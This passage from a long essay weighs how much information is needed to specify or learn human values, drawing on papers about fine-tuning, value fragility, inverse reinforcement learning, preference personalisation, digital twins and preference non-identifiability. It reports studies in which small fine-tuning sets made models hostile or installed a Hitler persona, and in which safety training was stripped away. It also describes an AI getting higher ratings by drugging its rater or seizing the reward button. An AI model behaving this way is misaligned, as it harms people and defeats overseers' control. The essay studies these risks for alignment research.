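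The LIMA model is long obsolete, but some later experiments changed models' behaviour with even less data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. It then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. The same year, OpenAI researchers reported that a few hundred harmless examples could reverse this kind of change. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 facts that fitted Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact was harmful or identified him, but the model adopted his persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects. In 2026, Microsoft researchers removed much of the safety training from 15 models by rewarding each one for complying with a single harmful request.

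So little data can have such a large effect because the model already contains most of the necessary information. If its pretraining data describes a million people, 20 bits are enough to pick out one of them, and 90 facts supply more than that. A good character should also take little data to specify. The instruction "Act like a careful and honest adviser" can be short because writers have described such people many times. But anyone who can retrain the model can replace that character with as little data as the developer used to install it. And none of these experiments taught a model values that were missing from its pretraining data, which are the values people would have to supply.

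| Specification | What the reader needs | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| List of 20 textbooks | A library and the ability to understand it | 530 |
| Yudkowsky's example | Not stated | 13,333 |
| Anthropic's constitution, 2023 | Training on text | 16,000 |
| Anthropic's constitution, 2026 | Training on text | 138,000 |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, February 2025 | Training on text | 170,000 |
| LIMA's 1,000 examples | Training on text | at most 3.6 million |
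| The 20 textbooks themselves | English and general knowledge | 60 million |
| Human genome | Chemistry and an enormous simulation | 6.2 billion |

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Language models seem to have made Yudkowsky's story outdated. A current model asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building would not suggest blowing the building up. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore think alignment is easier than they once did.

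Barnett accepted that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. He focused on two other problems that he thought MIRI had considered hard. The first was writing down a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and the second was getting an AI to pursue what it rated highly. He thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was well on the way to solving the first. A system that merely understood values might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 gave sensible moral judgements when people asked for them. It also generally did what users meant, even when their wording was loose.

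Barnett cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares as evidence of what MIRI had believed. Soares compared AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. He said the first difficulty was that the instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett argued that a language model can now fill in many of those omissions.

Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that his story was about how much information must get into a system's preferences, as opposed to its beliefs, and had never been about what an AI could understand. The device in the story isn't an AI. He allowed that putting the information into the preferences might be as easy as typing in 13,333 yes-or-no answers, which would take eighteen and a half hours at five seconds each. He thought it would be much harder, because a system can predict exactly what people would approve of without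 being disposed to do it.

Barnett answered that a function that reliably rates outcomes would simplify the problem. Developers would only have to make the AI pursue the function's ratings, and a pointer to a function is short even if the function is complicated. Yudkowsky objected that the function must exist physically somewhere. If the ratings come from a person pressing a button, a powerful AI might get higher ratings by drugging the person or seizing the button than by doing good work. Barnett was more hopeful that people could stay in control, since judging work is usually easier than doing it and other software can help.

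A commenter on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrated the same gap with a biologist who wants to grow meat from cells, which would need about 500 genetic changes. A colleague points out that a program can now score any genome for this purpose, which makes the goal simple to state. The biologist replies that the program doesn't alter the cells, and that she still can't make 500 precise changes.

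The comparison suits today's AI less well than it would have suited the AI of 2007. The experiments with small sets of examples show that developers can now easily change a model's behaviour in intended ways, but the training on insecure code showed that they are less able to predict what else will change. Barnett was right that a usable description of ordinary human judgement now exists, and that it was much easier to obtain than the old arguments suggested. Yudkowsky's reply is still relevant to systems much more powerful than those tested so far, because good behaviour in ordinary cases doesn't show what a system would do with options nobody has considered.

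Asking people more questions would not settle this dispute, because their answers would not change the behavior of a system that already knew what they valued but did something else.

### How tolerated error sets the length

A specification can be shorter if its author will accept some error. Rate-distortion theory, another part of Shannon's work, gives the exact exchange. Imagine that one dimension of a person's values is a number, such as how much privacy matters to her compared with convenience, and that this number follows a bell curve across the population. The fewest bits that can describe it to within a given average squared error are

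R = ½ log₂(variance / error)

The variance measures how widely people differ, and so how wrong a system would be on average if it assumed everyone was typical. If the tolerated error equals the variance, the formula gives zero bits, because that assumption is already accurate enough. As with the survey predictions, each halving of the typical error takes one more bit.

For 1,000 independent dimensions, the totals are:

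| Squared error, as a share of the variance | Typical error, as a share of the spread | Bits per dimension | Bits for 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 32% | 1.7 | 1,661 |
| 1% | 10% | 3.3 | 3,322 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 6.6 | 6,644 |

Knowing each dimension to 1% of its variance therefore takes about 3,300 bits, or about the information in 550 words of English. No distribution with the same variance needs more bits than a bell curve. The total is lower if the dimensions are related, as answers to survey questions are.

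By this formula, the number of separate things people care about affects the length much more than how exactly the system must know each one. Cutting the typical error to a tenth, from 10% of the spread to 1%, only doubles the length, while covering ten times as many dimensions makes the description ten times as long. Nobody has measured the number of dimensions, and 1,000 is only an illustration.

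The formula also shows why a low average error can hide a fatal omission. Suppose that one of the 1,000 dimensions is the dislike of repetition from Yudkowsky's essay, and that the specification leaves it out, which saves 3.3 bits. The average error over all the dimensions rises only from 1% of the variance to 1.1%, which few tests would detect, but the system has no information about how this person differs from the average person on that dimension. If it also lacks the population average, it may ignore the dislike of repetition entirely.

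Anyone who knew that this dimension was vital could reduce its squared error a hundredfold with only 3.3 more bits. The difficulty is that whoever writes the specification has to know that the dimension exists and that it matters more than most.

### When a small error is catastrophic

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows when a small error in a specification can be catastrophic. In its model, people assign a value to every possible state of the world. Training gives an AI its own values, which must pass some test of similarity to the human ones. As the AI's power grows, it makes the states it values highly more and more likely. Its values count as catastrophic if this always eventually drives human value to the lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and the AI's method of optimisation.

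One of their examples is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value the four settings at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn and crash. An AI assigns the same values to the first three settings but gives the crash a 1. It is wrong about only a quarter of the settings, but it will always choose the crash because it values that setting most.

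The general result for a finite number of states is just as strict. If people regard no state as perfect, catastrophic values can pass any test that allows even one state to be wrong. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, so a test would have to rule out an error rate of one in a million. Engineers trying settings at random would need about 3.1 million trials to have a 95% chance of finding a single bad setting.

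People who are easier to satisfy can tolerate more error. If they regard 200 of 1,000 states as perfect, and distinguish at least three levels of value, then a catastrophic AI must be wrong about all 200 and at least one more. A test that holds errors below 20.1% therefore excludes it. An AI that passes might still settle on a poor state, because the test excludes only values that guarantee the worst one.

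Cross and colleagues consider a test that lets the AI's values differ from human values by more than a chosen margin, but only on a chosen small share of states. When the states vary continuously, some catastrophic values pass this test, however small the margin and the share. The proof takes the human values and adds a spike of high value at the state that people consider worst. The spike is too narrow to fail the test, but a powerful enough optimiser will still end up at that state.

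This proves that such values exist, but not that training would produce them. Cross and colleagues call their construction "not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural values that pass a strict test to suit people well. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each set of values. Simple functions may be more likely than complicated ones, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so this assumption alone does not give a probability.

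The results depend on unlimited optimisation, so one remedy is to limit it. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, chooses at random from the best-scoring share of its options instead of always taking the top one. In a junction with 20 switches and one disastrous setting that the AI rates highest, an ordinary optimiser would always choose the disastrous setting. A quantilizer that picked from the top tenth would choose it about once in 105,000 times. It would also usually miss the best setting, but a designer who accepts that loss can use a much less accurate specification.

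The last of the three models in the paper is closest to the situation of a well-read AI, because the AI already cares about everything people care about and can be wrong only about how much of one good is worth giving up for another. Its choice will at least be efficient, meaning that nobody could get more of one good without losing some of another. But if there is an efficient outcome that people value very little, some AI that passes the test will aim for it. In the paper's example, a restaurant's AI cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and ends up serving as many meals as possible to customers who are not satisfied at all.

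How much people lose when an AI has their values wrong depends on which outcomes are possible. Suppose people value one unit of a first good as much as two units of a second, and the AI has these weights reversed. If there are 10 units to divide between the two goods, people would put all 10 into the first, for a value of 20. The AI puts all 10 into the second, for a value of 10, which is half the best possible value. Now suppose instead that the possible outcomes lie along a quarter circle with a radius of 10, so that concentrating on one good brings diminishing gains. The same AI then chooses a mixture and achieves 80% of the best possible value.

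The nurse's case could be of either kind. An assistant may know from text that she wants both to live longer and to stay in her own house. If a daily visit from a carer would give her most of both, misjudging how much she values each would do her little harm. If she has to choose between a nursing home and her house, the same mistake could put her in the nursing home.

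## How many answers does it take to learn one person's preferences?

When someone chooses between two options, the choice conveys at most one bit. If a quarter of a person's choices are wrong at random, each conveys at most

1 − (¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂ 4/3) = 0.19 bits

so a system needs more than five such answers to learn what one reliable answer would have told it. The total number of answers depends on how much the system has left to learn about the person and on how well it picks its questions.

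### Halving the possibilities

Suppose an assistant wants to know how many extra years of life would persuade the retired nurse to leave her house for a nursing home. If the figure could be any multiple of three months up to 16 years, there are 64 possibilities. The assistant can find the right one with six reliable answers by asking whether she would move for eight more years, then for four or twelve depending on her answer, and so on, halving the range each time.

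An assistant that picked the number of years at random would waste most of its questions on amounts it had already ruled out. After n random questions, the remaining range averages 2/(n + 2) of the original, so narrowing it to 1/64 takes about 126 questions.

If a quarter of her answers are wrong, learning six bits takes at least 32 answers. Asking each of the six questions 15 times and taking the majority answer would require 90, and about a tenth of the time at least one of the six results would still be wrong. A better method keeps a probability for each of the 64 possibilities, updates them after every answer, and chooses the next question to split the total probability in half. It then rechecks only the answers that look doubtful. Both methods assume that her mistakes are independent, but someone who misunderstands a question once will probably misunderstand it again.

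A good starting guess shortens the search. Suppose the assistant has read enough to be 90% sure that her figure is one of four neighbouring possibilities. It can first ask whether the figure is in that group. If she says yes, two more questions identify the figure, and if she says no, it takes up to six more. The average is about 3.4 questions instead of six, and a wrong guess adds only one question. If a quarter of her answers are wrong, the same guess lowers the minimum from 32 answers to about 15.

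### Twenty-one billion demonstrations

People can also show a system what they want by demonstrating a task. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how many demonstrations the system needs. They assume that an expert's reward at each moment is a weighted sum of features, such as which lane a car is in and whether it has hit anything. The system is given the features but not the weights. It estimates how much of each feature the expert's driving produces, then searches for a way of driving that produces about the same amounts. If the amounts match, the system does as well as the expert whatever the weights are.

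Their theorem guarantees success if the number of demonstrations, m, satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2k/δ)

- k is the number of features.
- γ is the discount factor. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, so a system with γ = 0.99 looks roughly 100 steps ahead.
- ε is the amount by which the system's total reward may fall short of the expert's.
- δ is the accepted probability of failure.

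With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and about 120 million for ten.

The online post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* treats these figures as the number of demonstrations needed to learn values. It says "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes 20 billion samples. The post argues that human values are learnable only because evolution shaped human motivation through a few channels, which keeps k small. The author is confident in the argument's direction but not in the numbers.

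The theorem cannot support the claim that complex values are unlearnable, because it shows only that a certain number of answers is enough, and fewer might also be enough.

The post also wrongly describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance. When γ = 0.99, the total reward can reach 1/(1 − γ), or 100, so 0.1 is only 0.1% of the maximum. A 10% tolerance would make ε equal to 10 and divide the required number by 10,000.

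Even the dependence on k comes mostly from how the proof works. Abbeel and Ng first use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, to limit the probability that the estimate for any one feature is off by more than a chosen amount. They add up this probability over all k features to limit the chance that any estimate is off by more than that. They then set the permitted error for each feature low enough that the combined error, measured as a distance in k dimensions, cannot exceed ε/2, and leave the other half of ε for imperfections in the search.

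That step puts k in front of the logarithm, and it is more cautious than their assumptions require. They assume that the sizes of the weights add up to at most one, so all the errors together cannot cost more than the largest single error. A method that matched every feature separately would need only

m ≥ 2 / (ε²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2k/δ)

By this formula, 1,000 features take only 1.8 times as many demonstrations as ten.

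| Version of the bound | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with ε = 0.1 | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Original, with a 10% tolerance (ε = 10) | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Without the factor k, with a 10% tolerance | 1,200 | 2,100 |

Experiments in the 2004 paper needed far fewer demonstrations than any of these. In one, an expert moved around a grid of 128 by 128 squares with rewards hidden in a few of its 64 regions, and 30% of attempted moves went in a random direction. The system came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, whereas the original bound for 64 features is about a billion.

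In a driving simulation, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many cars as possible. The system reproduced all five styles from one demonstration each. This test is less rigorous because the researchers chose among the resulting policies by inspection and had no true reward to score them against. Abbeel and Ng also point out that their method may never recover the expert's actual weights. It learns to act as the expert would in that task, which may not reveal what the expert would want in a different task.

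The number of dimensions still matters when a system has to learn the weights themselves. By the rate-distortion formula, placing a person on ten independent dimensions with a typical error of 10% of the spread takes 33 bits, and 1,000 dimensions take about 3,300. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, the system needs at least 176 answers for ten dimensions, which take about 15 minutes at five seconds each, and at least 17,600 for 1,000 dimensions, which take about 24 hours.

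So the post is right that values are easier to learn when they have fewer dimensions, but learning 1,000 dimensions would be tedious but still possible. The post also makes a testable prediction: if values have about ten dimensions, predictions of a person's choices should improve quickly up to about 150 comparisons and slowly after that.

### What a dimension leaves out

A commenter on the post objected that values with few dimensions may still need a long description. A language model may represent "elephant" as a single direction in its internal activity, but sending an alien one number would not explain elephants, because the number is useful only to a reader who already knows what an elephant is. The author agreed that the description of each dimension could be long, though not arbitrarily long.

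A system can still ask each person less when preferences vary along only a few dimensions. Once it has learned from text what makes a letter formal, it needs only a few bits to record how formal one person likes letters to be.

The post's evolutionary explanation is weaker. Another commenter pointed out that simple reward signals in the brain don't limit how complicated a person's values can become, since people also learn from long and varied lives. The nurse may have been born with a simple tendency to form attachments, but she became attached to the house only by living there for decades.

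### Six dimensions and fifteen answers

AI developers usually train one reward model on everyone's comparisons. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one user prefers formal responses and another prefers casual ones. A single model averages their choices, so it scores both styles about equally and satisfies neither user.

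Training a separate model for each user would take thousands of comparisons from each. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, instead describe each user's reward as a weighted sum of J shared functions:

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ¹φ¹(x, y) + … + λᵢᴶφᴶ(x, y)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, each φ scores the response on one quality, and the weights λ belong to user i. All users share the φ functions, which the system learns from many users' comparisons, so only the weights are unknown for a new user. One of the learned functions separated formal from informal responses, and another separated concise from elaborate ones.

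The method uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a user prefers y₁ to y₂ is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

When two responses differ by 1.1 in reward, the user has a 75% chance of choosing the better one, so a quarter of answers are wrong. If the user likes both equally, the choice is random and the answer reveals almost nothing. A good question is therefore one that the user can answer confidently but the system can't confidently predict. The system picks pairs of responses whose predicted difference in reward varies most across the weights that fit the user's earlier answers. With questions chosen this way, 15 answers did as well as more than 40 answers to random questions.

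In the main tests, a language model simulated 84 users, each with two preferences drawn from seven pairs of opposites. It also judged whether personalised responses were better than ordinary ones.

| Method | Win rate after 5 answers | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues' shared functions | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Variational preference learning, an earlier method | 78% | 80% | 80% |
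| PAL, an earlier method that places each user at a point in a shared space | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The way these users were constructed made them easy to learn. Identifying one of 84 equally likely people takes 6.4 bits of information, so it is not surprising that most of the improvement came within ten answers.

A test based on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people around the world, was more realistic, although a language model supplied many of the comparisons. With 40 answers per user, adding more than six shared functions helped little. Knowing six independent weights to within 10% of their spread would take about 20 bits. On the same data, responses based on people's own written instructions beat ordinary responses 62% of the time, while responses based on five comparisons beat them 77% of the time. This suggests that people can recognise what they like more easily than they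 can describe it.

Only one of the tests had real people making all the choices. Shenfeld and colleagues asked 28 volunteers for 15 comparisons each, then had each of them choose 15 times between a personalised response and the default from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The volunteers preferred the personalised response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%), compared with the 50% expected by chance. The shared functions were learned from the simulated users, so functions learned from real people might do better.

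The results agree with those of the *VISTA* system, which could keep most of the benefit after asking only 6% of a questionnaire. A few well-chosen answers can capture much of the variation a system is built to represent. But these experiments measured preferences about responses, such as their length and tone. If the nurse's attachment to her house affects none of the six functions, no number of comparisons will reveal it.

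### Shared concepts and short tests

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a system learns values faster if its judgments about which actions are similar match people's. Someone who learns that stealing a wallet is wrong can guess that stealing a phone is wrong too, but only if they notice that the two acts are alike.

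In their first experiment, each of 50 actions had a moral score from −3 to 3. A simple learning program repeatedly chose one of ten available actions and received that action's score plus random noise. The program also had a table of how similar the actions were. The researchers corrupted this table by different amounts across more than 2,300 runs, and stopped each run once the program had picked a best action five times in a row.

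For one type of program, a more accurate table was associated with higher average reward (correlation 0.75), fewer steps needed (−0.74) and fewer immoral actions along the way (−0.80). A sufficiently inaccurate table was worse than none. The effect comes partly from the study's design, because the researchers computed similarity from the moral scores themselves. A program with a perfect table therefore had little left to learn except which end of the scale was good. The researchers then collected ratings of 50 written actions from 220 people and found the same pattern with language models. This is better evidence because people judged the similarities separately from the morality.

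A system can also learn while it works. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh consider an assistant that performs a series of tasks for someone who steps in only when surprised by a poor choice. The person then demonstrates what the assistant should have done. Their effort depends on the number of surprises, and they spend no time confirming what the assistant already gets right. Because the assistant learns from its mistakes, this works for choosing dinners but not for irreversible decisions.

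Checking a system's guess about a person's values takes fewer answers than forming it. In 2021 Daniel Brown and colleagues proposed a test in which a person asks a machine a small set of questions to verify that its values match their own. If the system would get at least 5% of some set of questions wrong, 59 questions chosen at random from that set have a 95% chance of exposing a mistake, however many dimensions the person's values have. But the person must answer reliably, or their own mistakes will look like the system's. And 59 questions would almost never catch a much rarer fault, such as the one bad setting in a junction with 20 switches.

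### A two-hour interview

Interviews are another way to learn about one person, besides comparisons. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked about their life stories, families, health, money, religion and politics, and made up follow-up questions as it went. One of the last questions was what they valued most in life. The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

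In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different information about each participant and had it predict that person's answers to 150 survey questions. They had removed 27 other questions because they were almost the same as questions in the interview.

| Information about the person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None, guessing at random | 35.2% |
| None, always giving the sample's commonest answer | 59.3% |
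| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Age, sex, race and politics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The participants' consistency is a useful benchmark, because even a system that knew a person perfectly would mispredict answers that the person changes from one week to the next. The interview closed nearly half the gap between predictions based on demographics and this benchmark, and the interview and survey together closed about two-thirds. A smaller open model did better still, at 75.2%, after training on other participants' answers to the same questions.

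The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. At six characters per word and one bit per character, that is about 39,000 bits, or about 1/26,000 of the billion bits a person may remember. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, so the transcript cost at most 0.15 cents per bit.

Most of those bits weren't needed for this task. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. About 1,300 words, or 7,800 bits, therefore gave three-quarters of the improvement over demographics. The surveys took a median of 55 minutes and helped as much as the whole interview, though they had the advantage of resembling the questions whose answers the model was predicting.

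The amount of useful information may be even smaller. If all 150 questions had two equally popular answers, raising accuracy from 60.4% to 69.4% would amount to only 0.08 bits of information per question, or 12 bits in all. The real questions are more varied, and the same transcript could help predict thousands of other answers. But the calculation shows that a long interview can teach a system little about any particular set of choices.

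The interviews also revealed more about people's circumstances than about their values. By Claude's own labelling of 200 transcripts, participants stated or implied the answers to 70% of questions about facts and behaviour, but only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes. They directly stated the answers to just 1% of the attitude questions. The model had to infer the rest, for example by guessing a participant's view of the death penalty from her description of herself as very liberal.

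Interviews improved predictions about as much with a newer model as with an older one. With the older GPT-4o, accuracy was 56.2% from demographics and 65.6% from interviews. Claude Opus 5.5 raised both figures by about four points, so the interview still added about nine. This is what we would expect if interviews contain information about a person that even a better model can't infer from demographics.

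The model clearly failed to predict people's choices in economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Participants' own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Within a single game, the model's predictions from interviews had an average correlation of only 0.11 with what people did. The games measure generosity and trust when money is at stake, which may be closer to what people value than their survey answers are.

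The study also gives some evidence on how many dimensions people's views have. The direction along which people differed most accounted for 14% of the variation in participants' real answers, 43% in the simulations based on demographics, and 24% in those based on interviews and surveys. A model given little information about people makes their views look simpler than they are. Any estimate of dimensionality from simulated users, including the estimate of six shared functions, may therefore be too low.

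Park and colleagues disclose that several of them founded or hold shares in companies that sell simulations of people. They designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed.

### Digital twins from five hundred answers

A digital twin, in this research, is a language model given a large amount of data about one person so that it answers new questions as that person would. The best-known public data for building them is Twin-2K-500, which covers 2,058 Americans. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), each person's 500 answers include 279 to personality questions, 85 to tests of cognitive ability, and 136 to questions about demographics, economic preferences, common errors of judgement and prices. If every question had five options, 500 answers would contain at most about 1,160 bits, a thirtieth as much as an interview transcript.

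In the first study, the twins were 72% accurate on questions held back from them, which is 88% of the participants' own consistency. The study did not test how accurate a model would be with demographics alone.

Peng, Gui and colleagues made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Each participant's digital twin had all of that person's earlier answers, which had taken about 145 minutes to give.

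| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, answering at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, using the language model's usual answers | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. This is why random answers score so well. By this measure, adding the other 486 answers to the 14 demographic facts did not significantly improve accuracy.

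They did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins tell people apart. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while twins with full data might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 means the twins accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people.

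The weak results do not seem to come from a poor choice of model. The main tests used GPT-4.1, and the researchers also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The highest correlation from any version was 0.23. A summary a tenth as long as the full record did about as well. The twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal data than to those of the people they represented.

Part of the contrast with the interview study comes from how the two report their results. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes correlations across people on one question from correlations across one person's answers to many questions. Park's team reports a correlation of 0.86 for personality, but this is calculated across five traits within each person, and knowing which traits most people score highly on raises it. Across people, the correlation for personality traits using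 the interview was 0.56, still much higher than 0.20.

The remaining difference probably comes more from the questions. Park and colleagues tested survey questions on subjects that often came up in the interview or the other survey answers, while Peng and colleagues tested the twins on unfamiliar problems. Personal information stopped helping in the interview study's economic games, which were also less familiar. Park's team used a newer model, and its simulations from interviews and surveys matched the person's answers more often than they matched the answers of a model with no personal data. Nobody has yet tested that newer model on the 19 new studies.

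The harder test is more relevant for an assistant that will act on someone's behalf, because the nurse will need help with new decisions rather than ones she has already explained. The twins did worse on politics and on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable. They tended to give the acceptable answer on those questions, so an assistant might likewise assume that the nurse would do the respectable thing.

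A twin can predict a person's answers only as well as that person's own consistency allows. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) argues that a twin must also predict enough of the variation between people to justify collecting the data used to build it. If twins' answers have a correlation of 0.20 with real answers, adding them reduces the number of people a researcher needs to estimate an average by at most 4%, from 1,000 to 960. With a correlation of 0.56, the reduction is at most 31%. Neither figure accounts for the two hours or more that each person spent supplying the data.

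## Can answers alone settle what a person values?

The best digital twins still mispredict many of a person's answers. But even if an assistant had a perfect one and could predict everything the retired nurse would say or do in any situation, it might still not know what she values, because different values can lead to the same behaviour. Watching or questioning her further would not help, since the assistant could already predict what she would do or say. A person's values are identifiable if enough evidence of the available kind could single out one account of them. Counting bits assumes that values are identifiable, and that the person has definite values for the answers to reveal.

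### Three accounts of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, begin with a perfect prediction of this kind. They describe a person using three things:

- The policy, π, is what she would do in every possible situation.
- The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much she values it.
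- The planner, p, is everything that turns her values into actions, including her reasoning, habits and mistakes.

An account of the nurse is a pair (p, R), and it fits her behaviour if p(R) = π. Suppose she turns down every nursing home that anyone offers her. At least three accounts fit this and everything else she does:

| Account | What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | Whatever she does | Always takes the action she values most |
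| Self-defeating | The opposite of whatever she does | Always takes the action she values least |
| Goalless | Nothing | Follows a fixed set of habits |

The successful account gives a reward of 1 to the action she would take in each situation and 0 to every other action. A planner that picks the highest reward reproduces her behaviour exactly. The self-defeating account reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner pick the lowest. The goalless account sets every reward to zero, and its planner ignores them. An assistant that acted on the self-defeating account would move her into a nursing home.

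None of these is a sensible description of a person. Even the successful account treats every slip as intended, so if she forgets her pills, she must have wanted to forget them. A sensible account would give her recognisable goals and ordinary human failings. But that account also has a counterpart, with the opposite goals and reasoning, that fits her behaviour equally well.

A sensible account of a person's behaviour and its mirror image differ by a single bit. If both were equally likely at the start, a million observations of that behaviour would not reveal which is true. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that if two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions, the probabilities that a procedure using only those records picks the right action in each world add up to at most one. The procedure must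 therefore be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds.

In science, this kind of ambiguity is often harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of general relativity and a rival theory that makes identical predictions. No data could change their relative probability, but a physicist could use either one. An assistant can't simply use either account of what the nurse values, because two accounts that predict the same behaviour from the nurse can require opposite behaviour from the assistant.

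Asking her directly doesn't solve the problem, because what she says is also behaviour. When she says she wants to stay, the self-defeating account still fits if she always says the reverse of what she wants. Her answer counts as evidence only if the assistant assumes she is honest and knows what she wants.

### Why simplicity doesn't choose the right account

Most people would reject the self-defeating account as far-fetched. Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann test this rule, measuring an account's simplicity by its description length, K.

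Any account that fits must contain enough information to work out her policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. A short program can then turn the policy into any of the three accounts in the table. For the successful account, for example, the program only has to give 1 to the action in the policy and 0 to the rest. So for every account (p, R) that fits:

K(account in the table) ≤ K(p, R) + c

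Here c is the length of the short conversion program, so all three accounts are within c bits of the simplest possible account. The mirror image of any account is also about as simple as the original, because reversing the signs takes only a few more instructions.

A common rule halves an account's starting probability for each extra bit of length, so ten extra bits would make a mirror image about 1,000 times less likely than the original. But the choice of programming language may determine which of the two is shorter, and there is no agreed way to make that choice. Someone could design a language in which the correct account is a single digit. Armstrong and Mindermann rule out such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short.

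They also argue that a sensible account is much longer than the three in the table, because it would have to describe every human bias precisely, including how strong it is and whom it affects. If that made it 1,000 bits longer than the goalless account, the halving rule would make it 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely. They offer this as a conjecture, because proving it would require a formal definition of a sensible account, which would solve most of the problem. But even if the conjecture is false, the sensible account would at best be as likely as the other three.

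### Which assumptions help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One such assumption is that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the self-defeating account. They point out that people judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must share assumptions of this kind.

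In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house. Only one hand would beat hers, but Bob is betting as though he has it. She calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, believe he has the better hand and want to flatter him by letting him win. Either motive explains the call, even though she wants to win in the first case and lose in the second. Examining the procedure in her head might show whether she was estimating the odds or reading Bob, but only if the observer could tell what each part of the procedure meant.

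A text-trained model is trained on many accounts of players like Alice. Novels, advice columns and court reports are full of judgements that someone acted out of spite, didn't mean what they said or would regret a decision. A model that has learned to predict these judgements has learned the assumptions behind them, at least well enough to apply them to ordinary cases. It would not infer that the nurse turns down nursing homes because she wants to live in one.

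This doesn't refute the theorem, because writing about motives is also behaviour, and a model could predict all of it without treating any of it as correct. Someone must still decide that the system should interpret people as other people would. That decision can be stated briefly, as the argument over Yudkowsky's wishes showed. In practice, it rules out the most absurd accounts.

It helps less where people disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle. The nurse's case may be similar. Her refusal to visit a nursing home could come from love of her house or from a fear that would fade within a week of moving. Both are common, so even a model trained on a great deal of human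 writing would assign them nearly equal odds.

### What comparisons and demonstrations can identify

Most later theorems assume a particular planner and establish what can then be inferred from the data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a useful test of whether the remaining ambiguity matters. They group all the reward functions that would produce the same data. If the same action is best under every reward function in a group, the system can use any of them.

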